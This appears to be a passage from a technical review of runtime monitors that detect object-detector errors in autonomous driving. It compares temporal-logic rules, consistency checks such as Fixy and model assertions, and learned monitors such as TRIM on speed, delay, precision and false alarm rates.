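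The times also don't show how PerceMon would perform in heavier traffic. Ten objects is few compared with the 20 to 24 in the busiest frames of the street scenes that Hekmatnejad and colleagues used for their own timing tests. Doubling the objects from five to ten multiplied PerceMon's time by 39 for the first rule and 27 for the second, although the theory predicts a factor of about four. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't explain the jump. Some frames may have held many more objects than the average of ten, or the detector and simulator may have competed with PerceMon for the processor.

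If the time quadruples with each doubling of the number of objects from here, the overlap rule will take about 10 milliseconds with 40 objects, which would be fine in a car. If the time keeps growing by a factor of 27, the rule will take nearly half a second and be useless in a car. The published measurements do not rule out either rate.

### Why the cost grows with traffic

The predicted factor of four comes from the number of object variables in the rule. An object variable is a placeholder that the monitor fills with each object in turn. A rule with one variable, such as "every object has a class", needs one check per object. Both PerceMon rules have two variables, one for an object in the current frame and one for an object in the previous frame, so the monitor may have to check every pair. A third variable, such as one for something that might hide the object, means checking every triple.

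The number of combinations is the number of objects per frame raised to the power of the number of variables. Ten objects give 10, 100 or 1,000 combinations for one, two or three variables, and 40 objects give 40, 1,600 or 64,000. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the running time exponential, which is true with respect to the number of variables, but the engineer fixes that number when writing the rule. On the road, only the number of objects changes, and doubling it quadruples the work for a two-variable rule and multiplies it by eight for a three-variable rule.

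Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested this prediction with their STPL software. They altered data from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset to contain a chosen number of objects, then timed the software as it checked a three-variable rule on 25 frames. This was the occlusion rule they had also used to search KITTI's labels, which requires any object that vanishes to be hidden behind another.

| Maximum objects per frame | Time for 25 frames | Increase over the row above |
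|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 s | – |
| 10 | 0.44 s | 7.4 times |
| 20 | 2.4 s | 5.5 times |
| 40 | 20 s | 8.3 times |

The increases are close to the predicted factor of eight. Averaged over the 25 frames, checking takes about a tenth of a second per frame with 20 objects, which is the most a monitor can take and still keep up with ten frames per second. With 40 objects it takes 0.8 seconds per frame, so the monitor would fall further behind with every frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran these tests on an ordinary PC with a 1.8 GHz processor, and point out that a program could check many combinations in parallel.

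A program can also avoid some of this work by indexing its boxes by object ID. When a rule concerns only the same object in another frame, the program can then look up the right box directly instead of trying them all, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of objects. This would help less with the occlusion rule, because any other object in view might be the one in front.

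### Two ways to write one rule

Longer recordings also take more time to check, because a rule with a freeze operator can compare each frame with itself and every later frame. That makes 325 pairs in a recording of 25 frames and 20,100 in one of 200. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show that the worst-case time therefore grows with the square of the number of frames. It also grows with the length of the formula and the work needed to compute where boxes overlap.

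They timed several rules on unaltered DeepDrive data with up to 24 objects per frame. Four of them are two requirements, each written in two ways:

| Rule | Object variables | 25 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes never move or change size: compare each box with every later one | 2 | 1.25 s | 63.5 s |
| Boxes never move or change size: compare the area covered in all frames with the area covered in any | 1 | 0.006 s | 0.18 s |
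| A vanished object must be hidden: test for overlapping boxes | 3 | 2.23 s | 46.9 s |
| A vanished object must be hidden: test the distance between box centres | 3 | 1.16 s | 33.7 s |

The wording of a requirement can greatly affect how long it takes to monitor. Hekmatnejad and colleagues present the first two rows as statements of the same requirement, but over 200 frames the first takes about 360 times as long as the second. The first uses two variables and a freeze operator, while the second uses one variable and no freeze operator. A faster computer would hardly make up that difference in time.

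A rule's running time depends on more than its number of variables. The slowest rule in the table has only two, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues attribute its slowness to its larger number of spatial operations. Running time also depends on what the recording contains. The occlusion rule took 46.9 seconds on 200 DeepDrive frames but less than two seconds on the 390 frames of KITTI sequence 0008, perhaps because the KITTI frames had fewer objects in view.

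At ten frames per second, 200 frames cover 20 seconds of driving, so checking the slowest rule takes about three times as long as the drive itself. That would not matter to someone searching a dataset overnight. It also does not prove that the rule would be too slow in a car, because these programs process a whole recording at once. A monitor in a car can limit each rule to a short window and discard older frames, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider live monitoring practical for rules of that kind. Their class rule, which forbids an object from ever changing class, has no such limit, so a general-purpose monitor would have to store a record of every object detected since the drive began.

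The search tool by Anderson and colleagues avoids the problem because its patterns cannot follow one object across frames. The work for each new frame therefore grows only in proportion to the number of objects, at least when the pattern involves no spatial operations. In their CARLA simulation, which ran at 60 frames per second, the tool used one pattern to search back up to 200 frames for a traffic sign that a vehicle or pedestrian then covered. But the tool could not check either of PerceMon's rules, since both depend on recognising the same object in two frames.

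### Newer monitors are faster, with simpler rules

In *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) report the most thorough test on a real car. They ran the monitor on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer that costs about $55, in the boot of an autonomous car that drove 87 kilometres on public roads in two hours. The monitor checked 60 rules 85 times per second, which left 11.76 milliseconds for each round. Each round took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at most, so the monitor never missed a deadline in 612,000 rounds.

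SENTIL can check a rule over a time window without comparing every frame with every later one. Suppose a rule requires the distance to the car ahead to stay above a limit for ten seconds. The monitor needs only the smallest distance in that window. When a smaller reading arrives, the monitor discards any larger earlier readings, because they can never again be the smallest. On average, the work for each new reading stays the same however long the window is.

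SENTIL's rules are simpler than PerceMon's. They cover quantities that have a single value at any moment, such as following distance, acceleration and position in the lane. The monitor received the car's detections, but SENTIL's logic cannot express a rule about every object. This is why Quansah and Bonnah found the same computing times on empty highways and at crowded junctions. A rule about every object takes longest to check in heavy traffic, where a late alarm could do the most harm.

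The monitor reported 23 violations during the drive. Three occurred as the car merged into dense traffic and the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell too low. Quansah and Bonnah did not compare the violations with ground truth, so their test shows whether a cheap computer can evaluate 60 such rules in time, but not whether the alarms were right.

*Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) presents a monitor that does allow "for every object" in its rules. The monitor builds its list of names or identities as the data arrive and represents them compactly instead of trying each in turn. A rule can store an object's identity and class and compare them with later ones, so it can detect a change of class. But variables can hold only text, so a rule cannot store a box's coordinates and compare them with those in the next frame. The monitor therefore cannot check the 30% overlap rule unless another program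 calculates the overlap first.

### A fast monitor can still be late

Both computing time and the rule itself delay an alarm. The overlap rule by Hekmatnejad and colleagues compares a car's box with its boxes one, two and three frames later, so the monitor cannot confirm that the rule holds until the third of those frames arrives. nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so this takes 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 25 metres. A faster processor cannot shorten this wait, because the later frames have not been recorded yet.

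| Later frames needed | At 2 frames per second | At 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s, 8 m | 0.1 s, 2 m |
| 3 | 1.5 s, 25 m | 0.3 s, 5 m |
| 5 | 2.5 s, 42 m | 0.5 s, 8 m |

The distances are for a car at 60 km/h. The column for two frames per second applies more to tests on nuScenes labels than to real cars, whose cameras and lidars deliver frames much faster. At ten frames per second, the car travels five metres during the three-frame rule's window. But many rules set their window in seconds, and a higher frame rate doesn't shorten it. One rule by Hekmatnejad and colleagues requires the confidence for a clearly detected pedestrian to stay above 0.7 for the next second. The car travels 17 metres before a monitor can check the full second.

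Engineers can rewrite a forward-looking rule so that it refers only to the past, which suits a monitor that reads frames as they arrive, but the verdict on a given frame comes no sooner. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rules with a limited look-ahead, the rewritten rule gives the same verdict as the original, delayed by at least the length of the look-ahead. For example, a rule that looks 1.5 seconds ahead becomes a rule about the past 1.5 seconds, and the frame it judges is still 1.5 seconds old. Ulus allows only rules about the past in Reelay so that every verdict is immediate, but an engineer who wants to check what happened after a detection still has to wait for the later frames.

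How long a monitor has to wait depends on the rule. If confidence in the pedestrian has to stay above 0.7 for a second but falls to 0.4 after a tenth of a second, the rule is already broken. A monitor that checks each frame as it arrives can raise the alarm then, less than two metres after the first detection, while one that waits for a complete window raises it 15 metres further on. But a rule that gives a new object one second to receive a class cannot be broken before the second is over, so any monitor has to wait that long.

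## How well do consistency checks pick out real errors?

Researchers inspected alarms that consistency checks had raised on real detector output and typically found that about nine in ten pointed to real errors. They inspected only alarms, so their figures don't measure how many errors the checks missed. The temporal-logic studies report no comparable count of correct alarms.

### Four short checks for vehicles

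Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) introduced model assertions in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. Contacts at a self-driving company had told them that lidar and camera detectors sometimes disagree, and they had noticed other recurring faults in their own work on street video. They wrote four checks for such faults, each covering only vehicles and taking at most 60 lines of code.

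The flicker check raises an alarm when a vehicle disappears from the output and soon returns. *Albireo* (2026), which presents a video detection system for small computers, explains that these gaps occur because a detector scores each frame separately. A passing obstruction, a change of light, motion blur or a change in size can push a visible object's confidence below the threshold for a frame. Albireo fills these gaps by carrying an object forward for up to two frames if it was recently detected with confidence. A monitor placed after such a repair would receive an unbroken track, so the flicker check would not raise an alarm.

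The appear check covers the opposite case, a vehicle that shows up briefly with no match in nearby frames, as a ghost object would. Both checks depend on knowing which boxes belong to the same vehicle, so a matching step gives each new box an identity and keeps it for as long as the vehicle stays in the output. The engineer also sets a time window within which a vehicle may appear or disappear once, but not both.

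The multibox check raises an alarm when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. In one nuScenes image, the detector reported three trucks where there was one.

The agree check projects the lidar detector's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and compares them with the camera detector's boxes. One alarm came from a frame in which the camera detector had missed a car and the lidar detector had drawn too large a box around a truck. Kang and colleagues' sample code loops over only the lidar boxes, so a vehicle detected by the camera alone would not trigger the check.

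### Fifty alarms from each check

For each check, Kang and colleagues drew 50 alarms at random and looked at each to see whether the detector had made an error. Agree needs lidar, so they ran it on nuScenes. They ran flicker and appear on night-street, a widely used video of street traffic, because nuScenes has too few labelled frames per second for these checks. They ran multibox on both, and it is unclear from the published figure which dataset its 50 alarms came from.

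| Check | Data | Alarms that pointed to a detector error | Plausible range for the true precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | nuScenes | 49 of 50 (98%) | 90–99.6% |
| Flicker | Street video | 48 of 50 (96%) | 87–99% |
| Appear | Street video | 44 of 50 (88%) | 76–94% |
| Multibox | Street video, nuScenes or both | 50 of 50 (100%) | 93–100% |

The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of true values compatible with a small sample. If the true precision of `agree` were 90%, a sample of 50 alarms would still contain at least 49 correct ones about 3% of the time, so 90% is near the lower limit of what the result allows. With a measured precision of 98%, anywhere from one in 250 to one in ten alarms could be false. The intervals account only for chance in drawing the 50 alarms, not for how precision might change in another city or with another camera or detector.

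The table's figures for flicker and appear don't count errors in the matching step. Both checks reach 100% if those errors count, so the matching step caused the other eight alarms. These would have been correct alarms about identity errors if the car's own tracker had supplied the identities. But the matching was part of the checks, so the eight were false alarms, and the table's lower figures are the right ones for judging a monitor.

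High precision was also easier to reach in these tests than it would be in a car with good detectors, because precision depends on how common errors are. The camera detector was SSD, which its developers had trained on still photographs. Its average precision was 34.4% on the street video and only 10.6% on nuScenes. With a detector that weak, many busy frames contain some error, so even random alarms might often have been right. Kang and colleagues did not report a comparison with random alarms.

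A retraining experiment gives some independent support for the flicker check. Kang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of street video, 750 of which the check had flagged, and used a program to fill in missing boxes from neighbouring frames. Training on these frames raised SSD's average precision from 34.4% to 49.9% without any new human labels. Such a gain would be unlikely if most of the alarms had been false.

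The checks also found some wrong boxes with confidence scores as high as the 94th percentile, which a monitor that flagged only uncertain boxes would have missed.

### Why a sample of alarms gives no detection rate

Inspecting alarms cannot give a detection rate, however many are inspected, because it leaves out every error the monitor missed.

Suppose the flicker check raises 1,000 alarms in a long video and 960 of them are correct. The check caught 80% of the detector's errors if there were 1,200 in all, but only 2% if there were 48,000. A researcher who inspected 50 of the alarms couldn't tell which was the case. Nor could they work out the false alarm rate, because the 40 false alarms might have come from 1,000 error-free frames or from 100,000.

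As with the temporal-logic rules, the researcher would also have to inspect a sample of the frames the monitor did not flag, which is slow when errors are rare. If 1% of those frames contain an error, checking 300 will turn up about three. For the agree check, the existing nuScenes labels could have replaced most of this inspection.

Kang and colleagues measured a detection rate once, for errors in human labels. Scale AI, a commercial labelling company, drew and labelled 469 boxes in 1,000 random frames of the street video. The researchers verified every box by hand and found 32 with the wrong class. They then ran a check that followed each vehicle through the video and required its label to stay the same. It caught four of the 32 errors, or 12.5%, though the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 28%.

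Annotators made these errors, and a detector's errors may differ, but the result shows that a check can seem reasonable and still have a low detection rate. Kang and colleagues do not explain why the check missed the other 28 errors. Some vehicles may have appeared in only one labelled frame, which leaves nothing to compare. An annotator who mistakes a van for a car may also do so every time, so the labels would still be consistent.

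### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

Detectors also repeat their errors. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured how often a detector treats the same object differently in two successive frames. They start with the objects that the ground truth places in both frames and subtract those that the detector found in one frame but not in the other. Dividing the result by the number of shared objects gives the consistency:

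consistency = (shared objects − objects found only in the first frame − objects found only in the second frame) / shared objects

In one example, four people appear in two images taken 0.03 seconds apart. The detector misses a woman in the first image and a man in the second. It finds three of the four people each time, but its consistency is (4 − 1 − 1) / 4, or 50%. If it had missed the woman both times, its consistency would have been 100%.

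Tung and colleagues ran four well-known detectors on eleven videos from the MOT collection, two of them from KITTI. Consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, so about 3% to 17% of the objects shared by two frames were detected in one and missed in the other. A check like flicker can find only this kind of error.

The measure requires ground truth, so it cannot serve as a monitor itself, but it could show how many errors in a given video this kind of monitor can catch at best.

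### When both sensors miss the same object

A lidar detector can find an object that the camera detector misses in every frame. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recording which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

They did not test a monitor, but their counts give an upper limit on the share of missed objects that one could reveal by comparing the two detectors. Such a comparison can reveal a missed object only if exactly one detector found it. The last column below gives these objects as a share of all those that at least one detector missed.

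| Distance from the car | Found by both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Misses that a comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 82% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 63% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 50% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 28% |

Even a perfect comparison of these two detectors would fail to reveal half of the missed objects. It would work best close to the car, where a missed object is most urgent, and worst beyond 50 metres, where an early warning would leave more time to brake. For pedestrians at all distances, both detectors missed 37.1%.

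The limit differs by sensor. The camera detector missed 53.6% of all objects, and the lidar detector found about two in five of those. The lidar detector missed 39.8%, and the camera detector found only about one in five of those. An agree check that goes through only the lidar boxes would reveal none of the lidar detector's misses.

These percentages would change with better detectors or a different matching rule. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the reported box, seen from above, overlapped the labelled one by more than 30% of the area they cover together. Both detectors may therefore have reported slightly misplaced boxes for some of the objects in the "neither" column. The study covers only missed objects, so it sets no limit for ghost objects.

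Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe the same limit in general terms. Using data from CARLA, they tested systems that combine several detectors by voting. They define coverage as the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty as the share that all of them get right. Suppose two detectors process an image containing a person, a bicycle and a dog. If both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, coverage is two thirds and certainty is one third.

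Voting cannot correct an error that all the detectors share, so a combined system cannot do better than its coverage. A monitor that compares detectors is limited in the same way, because it can detect errors only where the detectors disagree. The share of objects on which they disagree is the difference between coverage and certainty. In the results from Cao and colleagues, coverage is 68.8% and certainty is 37.8%, so the detectors disagree on 31% of objects.

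### Fixy learns what normal objects look like

Handwritten checks find only the faults that an engineer has thought of. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) presents Fixy, a system that learns from existing labels instead. An engineer names some properties of an object, such as its speed and the volume of its bounding box, and Fixy estimates from the labels which values are common for each class. For a truck, for example, a speed of 30 miles per hour is far more common than 300.

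To judge a new track, Fixy looks up how plausible each of its values is, takes the natural logarithms and averages them. Kang and colleagues give the example of a truck in two successive frames. Its box has a volume of 44.8 cubic metres in the first and 45.9 in the second, and its speed between them is 2 metres per second. If the plausibility values are 0.37 and 0.39 for the volumes and 0.21 for the speed, the score is:

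(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

Averaging makes tracks of different lengths comparable. The score is meaningful only for ranking tracks, with more plausible ones closer to zero. If the truck's box had jumped far enough to give its speed a plausibility of 0.01, the score would have been −2.18.

Fixy ranks tracks by plausibility, and the order depends on which errors the user wants to find. To find objects that annotators missed, it discards any lidar detector tracks that overlap a human label. It then ranks the most plausible remaining tracks first, because something that looks and moves like a truck but has no label is probably a truck that the annotators overlooked. To find the detector's errors, it replaces each plausibility with one minus its value, so the least plausible tracks come first.

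Because of its formula, the second ranking gives little weight to one impossible speed when the object's other values are normal. It now correctly ranks the jumping truck (−0.32) above the ordinary one (−0.40), but it ranks a track with mildly unusual values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 higher still, at −0.31.

Fixy processes a 15-second scene in less than five seconds on one processor core, but it is designed to check recorded data in batches. It ranks tracks for a person to inspect, whereas a monitor in a car would also need a threshold for raising an alarm.

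### Finding objects that annotators missed

Kang and colleagues first tested Fixy by searching for label errors. They fully audited one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data and found 24 objects that the annotators had not labelled. Fixy had ranked 18 of them among its top ten tracks for each class, a detection rate of 75%. With four classes (cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles), an auditor would have had to inspect at most 40 tracks. Because there were only 24 errors, the plausible range for the detection rate is 55% to 88%, and a single scene is little evidence about others.

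Both the annotators and an earlier internal audit had missed a motorcycle that was close to the test car but visible for less than a second between other vehicles. Fixy ranked it highly because the detector's boxes for it were consistent and of a normal size.

On a public dataset from Lyft's self-driving project, Kang and colleagues measured precision instead, because there were too many label errors to count them all. They compared Fixy with a consistency check from the 2020 study, ordering that check's alarms either at random or by the detector's confidence:

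| Ranking method | Correct among the top ten, Lyft | Correct among the top ten, internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixy | 69% | 76% |
| Handwritten check, ordered by confidence | 39% | 71% |
| Handwritten check, in random order | 32% | 49% |

Fixy's lead over the handwritten check is large on the Lyft data but only five percentage points on the internal data when the check's results are ranked by the detector's confidence. Kang and colleagues trained the internal detector on labels that auditors had already corrected, and report that its predictions were better calibrated. Better calibration would make confidence a better guide to which unlabelled objects are real.

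The Lyft precision figures also cover only the 32 scenes in which Kang and colleagues found label errors, out of the 46 they searched. In a scene without label errors, every track that Fixy proposes is a false alarm. If Fixy had proposed as many tracks per scene in the other 14, its precision over all 46 would have been about 48%. The comparison between the methods would still hold, but an auditor who doesn't know in advance which scenes contain errors should expect the lower figure.

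Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, ran a much larger test of other methods, which use a detector to find label errors. They had people relabel KITTI, with at least 11 judging the class of each object, and compared the new labels with the old ones. This gave them a list of real label errors, mostly objects missing from the old labels, which they used to measure the methods' detection rate and precision.

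The best method, also one of the simplest, ranks every detection that matches no label by the detector's confidence. On KITTI, it found 62% of the label errors with a precision of 57%. Three more elaborate methods found between 16% and 34%, with precision between 21% and 51%. These are best-case figures, because Penquitt and colleagues used the threshold that gave each method its best balance between precision and the share of errors found. Inspecting every unmatched detection would have found almost all the errors, but fewer than 2% of those detections would have corresponded to one.

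Penquitt and colleagues found that methods that had worked well on artificial label errors performed worse on real ones. They did not test Fixy, so their results don't show how it would compare on KITTI.

### Detector errors that the handwritten checks missed

In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues used Fixy to look for a lidar detector's errors without giving Fixy any human labels for the scenes. They ran the flicker, appear and multibox checks on five Lyft scenes and removed everything the checks flagged. Fixy then ranked what was left, and the researchers inspected the ten most suspicious items in each scene.

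Of these items, 82% were real detector errors. For comparison, Kang and colleagues tried uncertainty sampling, which picks detections whose confidence is close to a threshold, and 42% of its choices were errors. With ten items from each of five scenes, these figures correspond to about 41 and 21 errors out of 50. The plausible ranges, 69% to 90% and 29% to 56%, do not overlap. Fixy found some errors with detector confidence as high as 95%, far from any threshold that uncertainty sampling would use.

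The handwritten checks missed many of these errors because the tracks had no gaps, which the flicker check looks for, and lasted more than two frames, too long for the appear check to apply. In one example, the detector's box for an object overlapped from frame to frame but changed implausibly. Checking whether the box exists misses such an error, which a check on its volume or speed can find.

The experiment shows that the three checks missed around 40 errors in five scenes, but it doesn't establish their detection rate. The rate would be 91% if they had caught 400 errors and missed only these 40, but 9% if they had caught 40 and missed 400. The count of missed errors leaves out those ranked below Fixy's top ten in each scene and any that Fixy also scores as normal.

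### Where a van should not be

*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that also learns from labels but outputs only yes or no. An abstraction here is a simplified record that covers every case regarded as normal. Ferreira and colleagues classify this monitor as a consistency check with learned patterns, unlike the flicker check, which relies on expert knowledge.

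The first part of the monitor records where objects of each class appear. Chen and colleagues divided the KITTI image into 54 rectangular regions. From the labels in eleven recordings, the monitor stores the classes that appear in each region and the smallest and largest size of each class there. It raises an alarm if a detection's class has never appeared in that region or if its size is outside the stored range. In one image, the detector mistook a traffic light for a van, and the monitor flagged the detection because it was smaller than any van recorded in that region.

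The monitor also stores pairs of successive frames to learn where objects normally disappear, mostly at the sides of the image. If a car disappears in the middle, the monitor reports a lost object. Unlike PerceMon's rule for consistent detections, this check can raise the alarm in the first frame without the car.

The second part finds changes of class. Trackers often match only objects of the same class, so when a "truck" becomes a "tram", such a tracker records one object disappearing and another arriving. Chen and colleagues hide the classes from the tracker, let it match objects by position and appearance, and then compare the classes. The tracker can mix up vehicles that are close together, so the monitor can accept any object within a chosen distance as a possible match and raise an alarm only if none of them has the original class. In the tests, Chen and colleagues set this distance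 to zero.

To test the monitor, they first altered KITTI's labels at random and counted how many alterations it caught. Then they ran it on the output for five recordings from Faster R-CNN, a detector they had adapted to KITTI, and checked the alarms by hand.

| Type of alarm | Altered labels: errors caught | Altered labels: precision | Real detector output: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual location | 27 of 34 (79%) | 84% | 4 of 4 |
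| Unusual size | 47 of 50 (94%) | 89% | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Lost object | 109 of 112 (97%) | 92% | 486 of 565 (86%) |
| Change of class | 180 of 180 (100%) | 99% | 153 of 167 (92%) |
| All types | 363 of 376 (97%) | 94% | 685 of 786 (87%) |

Chen and colleagues report an overall success rate of 84% for the real detector, but the counts in their results give 87%. Both figures are close to the 2020 study's result for the appear check, and they come from many more alarms and a detector trained for the task. Lost objects accounted for 72% of the alarms. Only four alarms concerned an unusual location, too few to judge that check.

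The monitor took between 39 and 72 milliseconds per frame on average in the five recordings, and up to 155 milliseconds at worst. At KITTI's ten frames per second, it would usually keep up but sometimes fall behind. Tracking took most of this time, because the monitor follows objects by their appearance in the image instead of only comparing boxes.

An alarm from the first part of this monitor means that something is unusual compared with eleven recordings, but it may still be correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results on location to the low variety of those recordings. A pedestrian in the middle of a fast road may well be in a region where the labels contain no pedestrians, and the monitor would then flag a correct detection when it is most important for the car to act on it. More recordings would reduce such false alarms, but they would also widen what counts as normal, so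 the monitor would miss more real errors.

The 97% detection rate applies only to the altered labels. A random alteration stands out because the labels around it are correct, whereas a real detector can misplace an object or give it the wrong class for many frames in a row. Chen and colleagues checked only the alarms raised on the real detector's output, so they measured the precision of those alarms (87%) but not the share of the detector's errors that raised one.

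## How many false alarms come with a high detection rate?

One recent monitor, TRIM, had to flag half of all error-free frames to catch 80% of the frames in which a lidar detector had missed a road user. TRIM is a learned monitor, trained on labelled examples of the detector's misses, rather than a temporal-logic rule or a consistency check. Its developers measured false alarms across the whole range of thresholds, on misses that occurred naturally. No published test of a temporal-logic rule or consistency check appears to do the same.

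### Moving the threshold

Suppose a monitor gives each frame a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores when a miss seems more likely. Four frames contain a miss and get scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Five error-free frames get scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Alarm if the score is above | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
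| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. AUROC summarizes this trade-off in one number. Pairing each of the four frames that contain a miss with each of the five error-free frames gives 20 pairs. The frame with the miss scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

AUROC gives equal weight to all thresholds, including those no engineer would choose, so researchers often also report the false alarm rate at 95% recall. They lower the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the errors, then measure the share of error-free items it flags. A monitor that guesses at random would flag 95% of them. Neither measure reflects how rare errors are, so Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are much rarer than correct outputs.

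### What TRIM measures

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitored CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on nuScenes. Like other neural networks, CenterPoint processes its input in layers. Each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel responds to a different pattern in the scene. The layer's output is called its activations.

Storing complete grids for several frames would take too much memory and computing time, so TRIM reduces each channel's grid to five numbers: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses an early layer with 128 channels and a middle layer with 256, which gives 5 × (128 + 256) = 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network uses these numbers from the current frame and the previous three, a span of 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that CenterPoint has missed something in the current frame. The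 network takes 0.16 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor, and calculating the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a high-end graphics card.

Unlike a monitor of the object list, TRIM needs access to the detector's internals. That access gives it a chance of catching an object that the detector misses in every frame.

The test counted a frame as an error if at least one labelled road user in the forward corridor had no prediction of the same class within three metres. The corridor reached 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. Three metres is a generous limit, since a pedestrian who is in the road but reported on the pavement could count as found. Predictions with confidence just above 0.1 also counted, though a planner might ignore them. But one missed trailer 45 metres away made the frame an error, just as a missed pedestrian at five metres did.

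Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 560 scenes, tuned it on 140 and tested it on another 150. The test scenes had 6,019 frames, of which 918 (15.25%) contained a miss.

### False alarms at each detection rate

The first two columns give the published rates, averaged over three training runs. The other columns follow from them and the number of test frames.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Frames with a miss flagged, of 918 | Error-free frames flagged, of 5,101 | Precision |
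|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

If a monitor had flagged frames at random, about 15% of its alarms would have been correct. TRIM's alarms were correct more often than that at every setting in the table, but never twice as often. At a detection rate of 99%, every version that Yatbaz and colleagues tried flagged more than 90% of the error-free frames. They conclude that TRIM should supplement other evidence and not raise alarms on its own.

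These rates also depend on a threshold chosen using the test labels. In a car, engineers would have to fix the threshold beforehand, and the detection rate could then be higher or lower than planned. When Yatbaz and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.5, the detection rate averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across training runs.

It is unclear how much of TRIM's modest success comes from recognising busy scenes. Yatbaz and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when the detector's highest confidence in a frame was low, but this gave an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing. They think this is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, at least one of which usually gets a high confidence. A monitor could exploit this pattern by counting the detected objects, but they did not report testing such a monitor.

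### What the earlier frames add

Yatbaz and colleagues compared TRIM with a version that used the same two layers but only the current frame.

| | One frame | Four frames |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| False alarm rate at 80% recall | 53.5% | 50.2% |
| False alarm rate at 95% recall | 81.8% | 75.9% |

At 80% recall, the three extra frames prevent about 170 of some 2,700 false alarms. This small improvement depends on the layers used. When Yatbaz and colleagues added a third, later layer, the false alarm rate at 95% recall was 82.7% with four frames and 82.6% with one. They also compared all seven combinations of the three layers on the test scenes, so the figures for the best combination may slightly overstate its performance.

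Comparing the two versions at a single threshold would have been misleading, because the same threshold gave them different balances between detections and false alarms. With both thresholds at 0.5, the one-frame version caught 73.5% of the errors and the four-frame version caught 66.1%. But the one-frame version also flagged 47.3% of the error-free frames, compared with 37.0% for the four-frame version.

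TRIM can also be used to predict misses in future frames. A three-layer version had an AUROC of 0.697 for misses half a second ahead and 0.687 for those 1.5 seconds ahead, about the same as for the current frame (0.692). These predictions are less valuable if the misses have already begun. A car that the detector misses now may well still be missed half a second later, and Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that such persistent errors may account for part of the result.

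### When misses are rarer

If *p* is the share of frames that contain an error, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

precision = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In 1,000 frames like those in the TRIM test, about 152 contain a miss. At 80% recall, TRIM flags 122 of them, along with 425 of the 848 error-free frames. With a better detector or easier roads, fewer frames would contain a miss. If the two rates stayed the same, precision would fall:

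| Frames with a miss, per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 (as in the test) | 122 | 425 | 22% |
| 50 | 40 | 477 | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 497 | 2% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of an error by *d*/*f*, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. For TRIM, this factor is 0.80/0.502, or about 1.6, at 80% recall, 2.1 at 50% recall, and 1.25 at 95%. If 5% of frames contain a miss, the odds before any alarm are 1 to 19, so the factor would have to be 19 for half of the alarms to be correct. At 80% recall, TRIM would need a false alarm rate of about 4% to reach that, a twelfth of its actual rate.

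The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so 1,000 of them cover just over eight minutes. 425 false alarms in that time would be one every 1.2 seconds on average. A driver might experience them as fewer, longer alarms, because successive frames are similar and TRIM's four-frame windows overlap. Yatbaz and colleagues do not report how the alarms cluster.

### A similar monitor for camera detectors

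In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) also trained a monitor on a detector's activations, but used camera images from KITTI and Berkeley DeepDrive. An image counted as an error if any labelled vehicle or person had no matching box. The AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, depending on the dataset and detector. These figures are higher than TRIM's, but the sensors, data and definitions of an error all differ.

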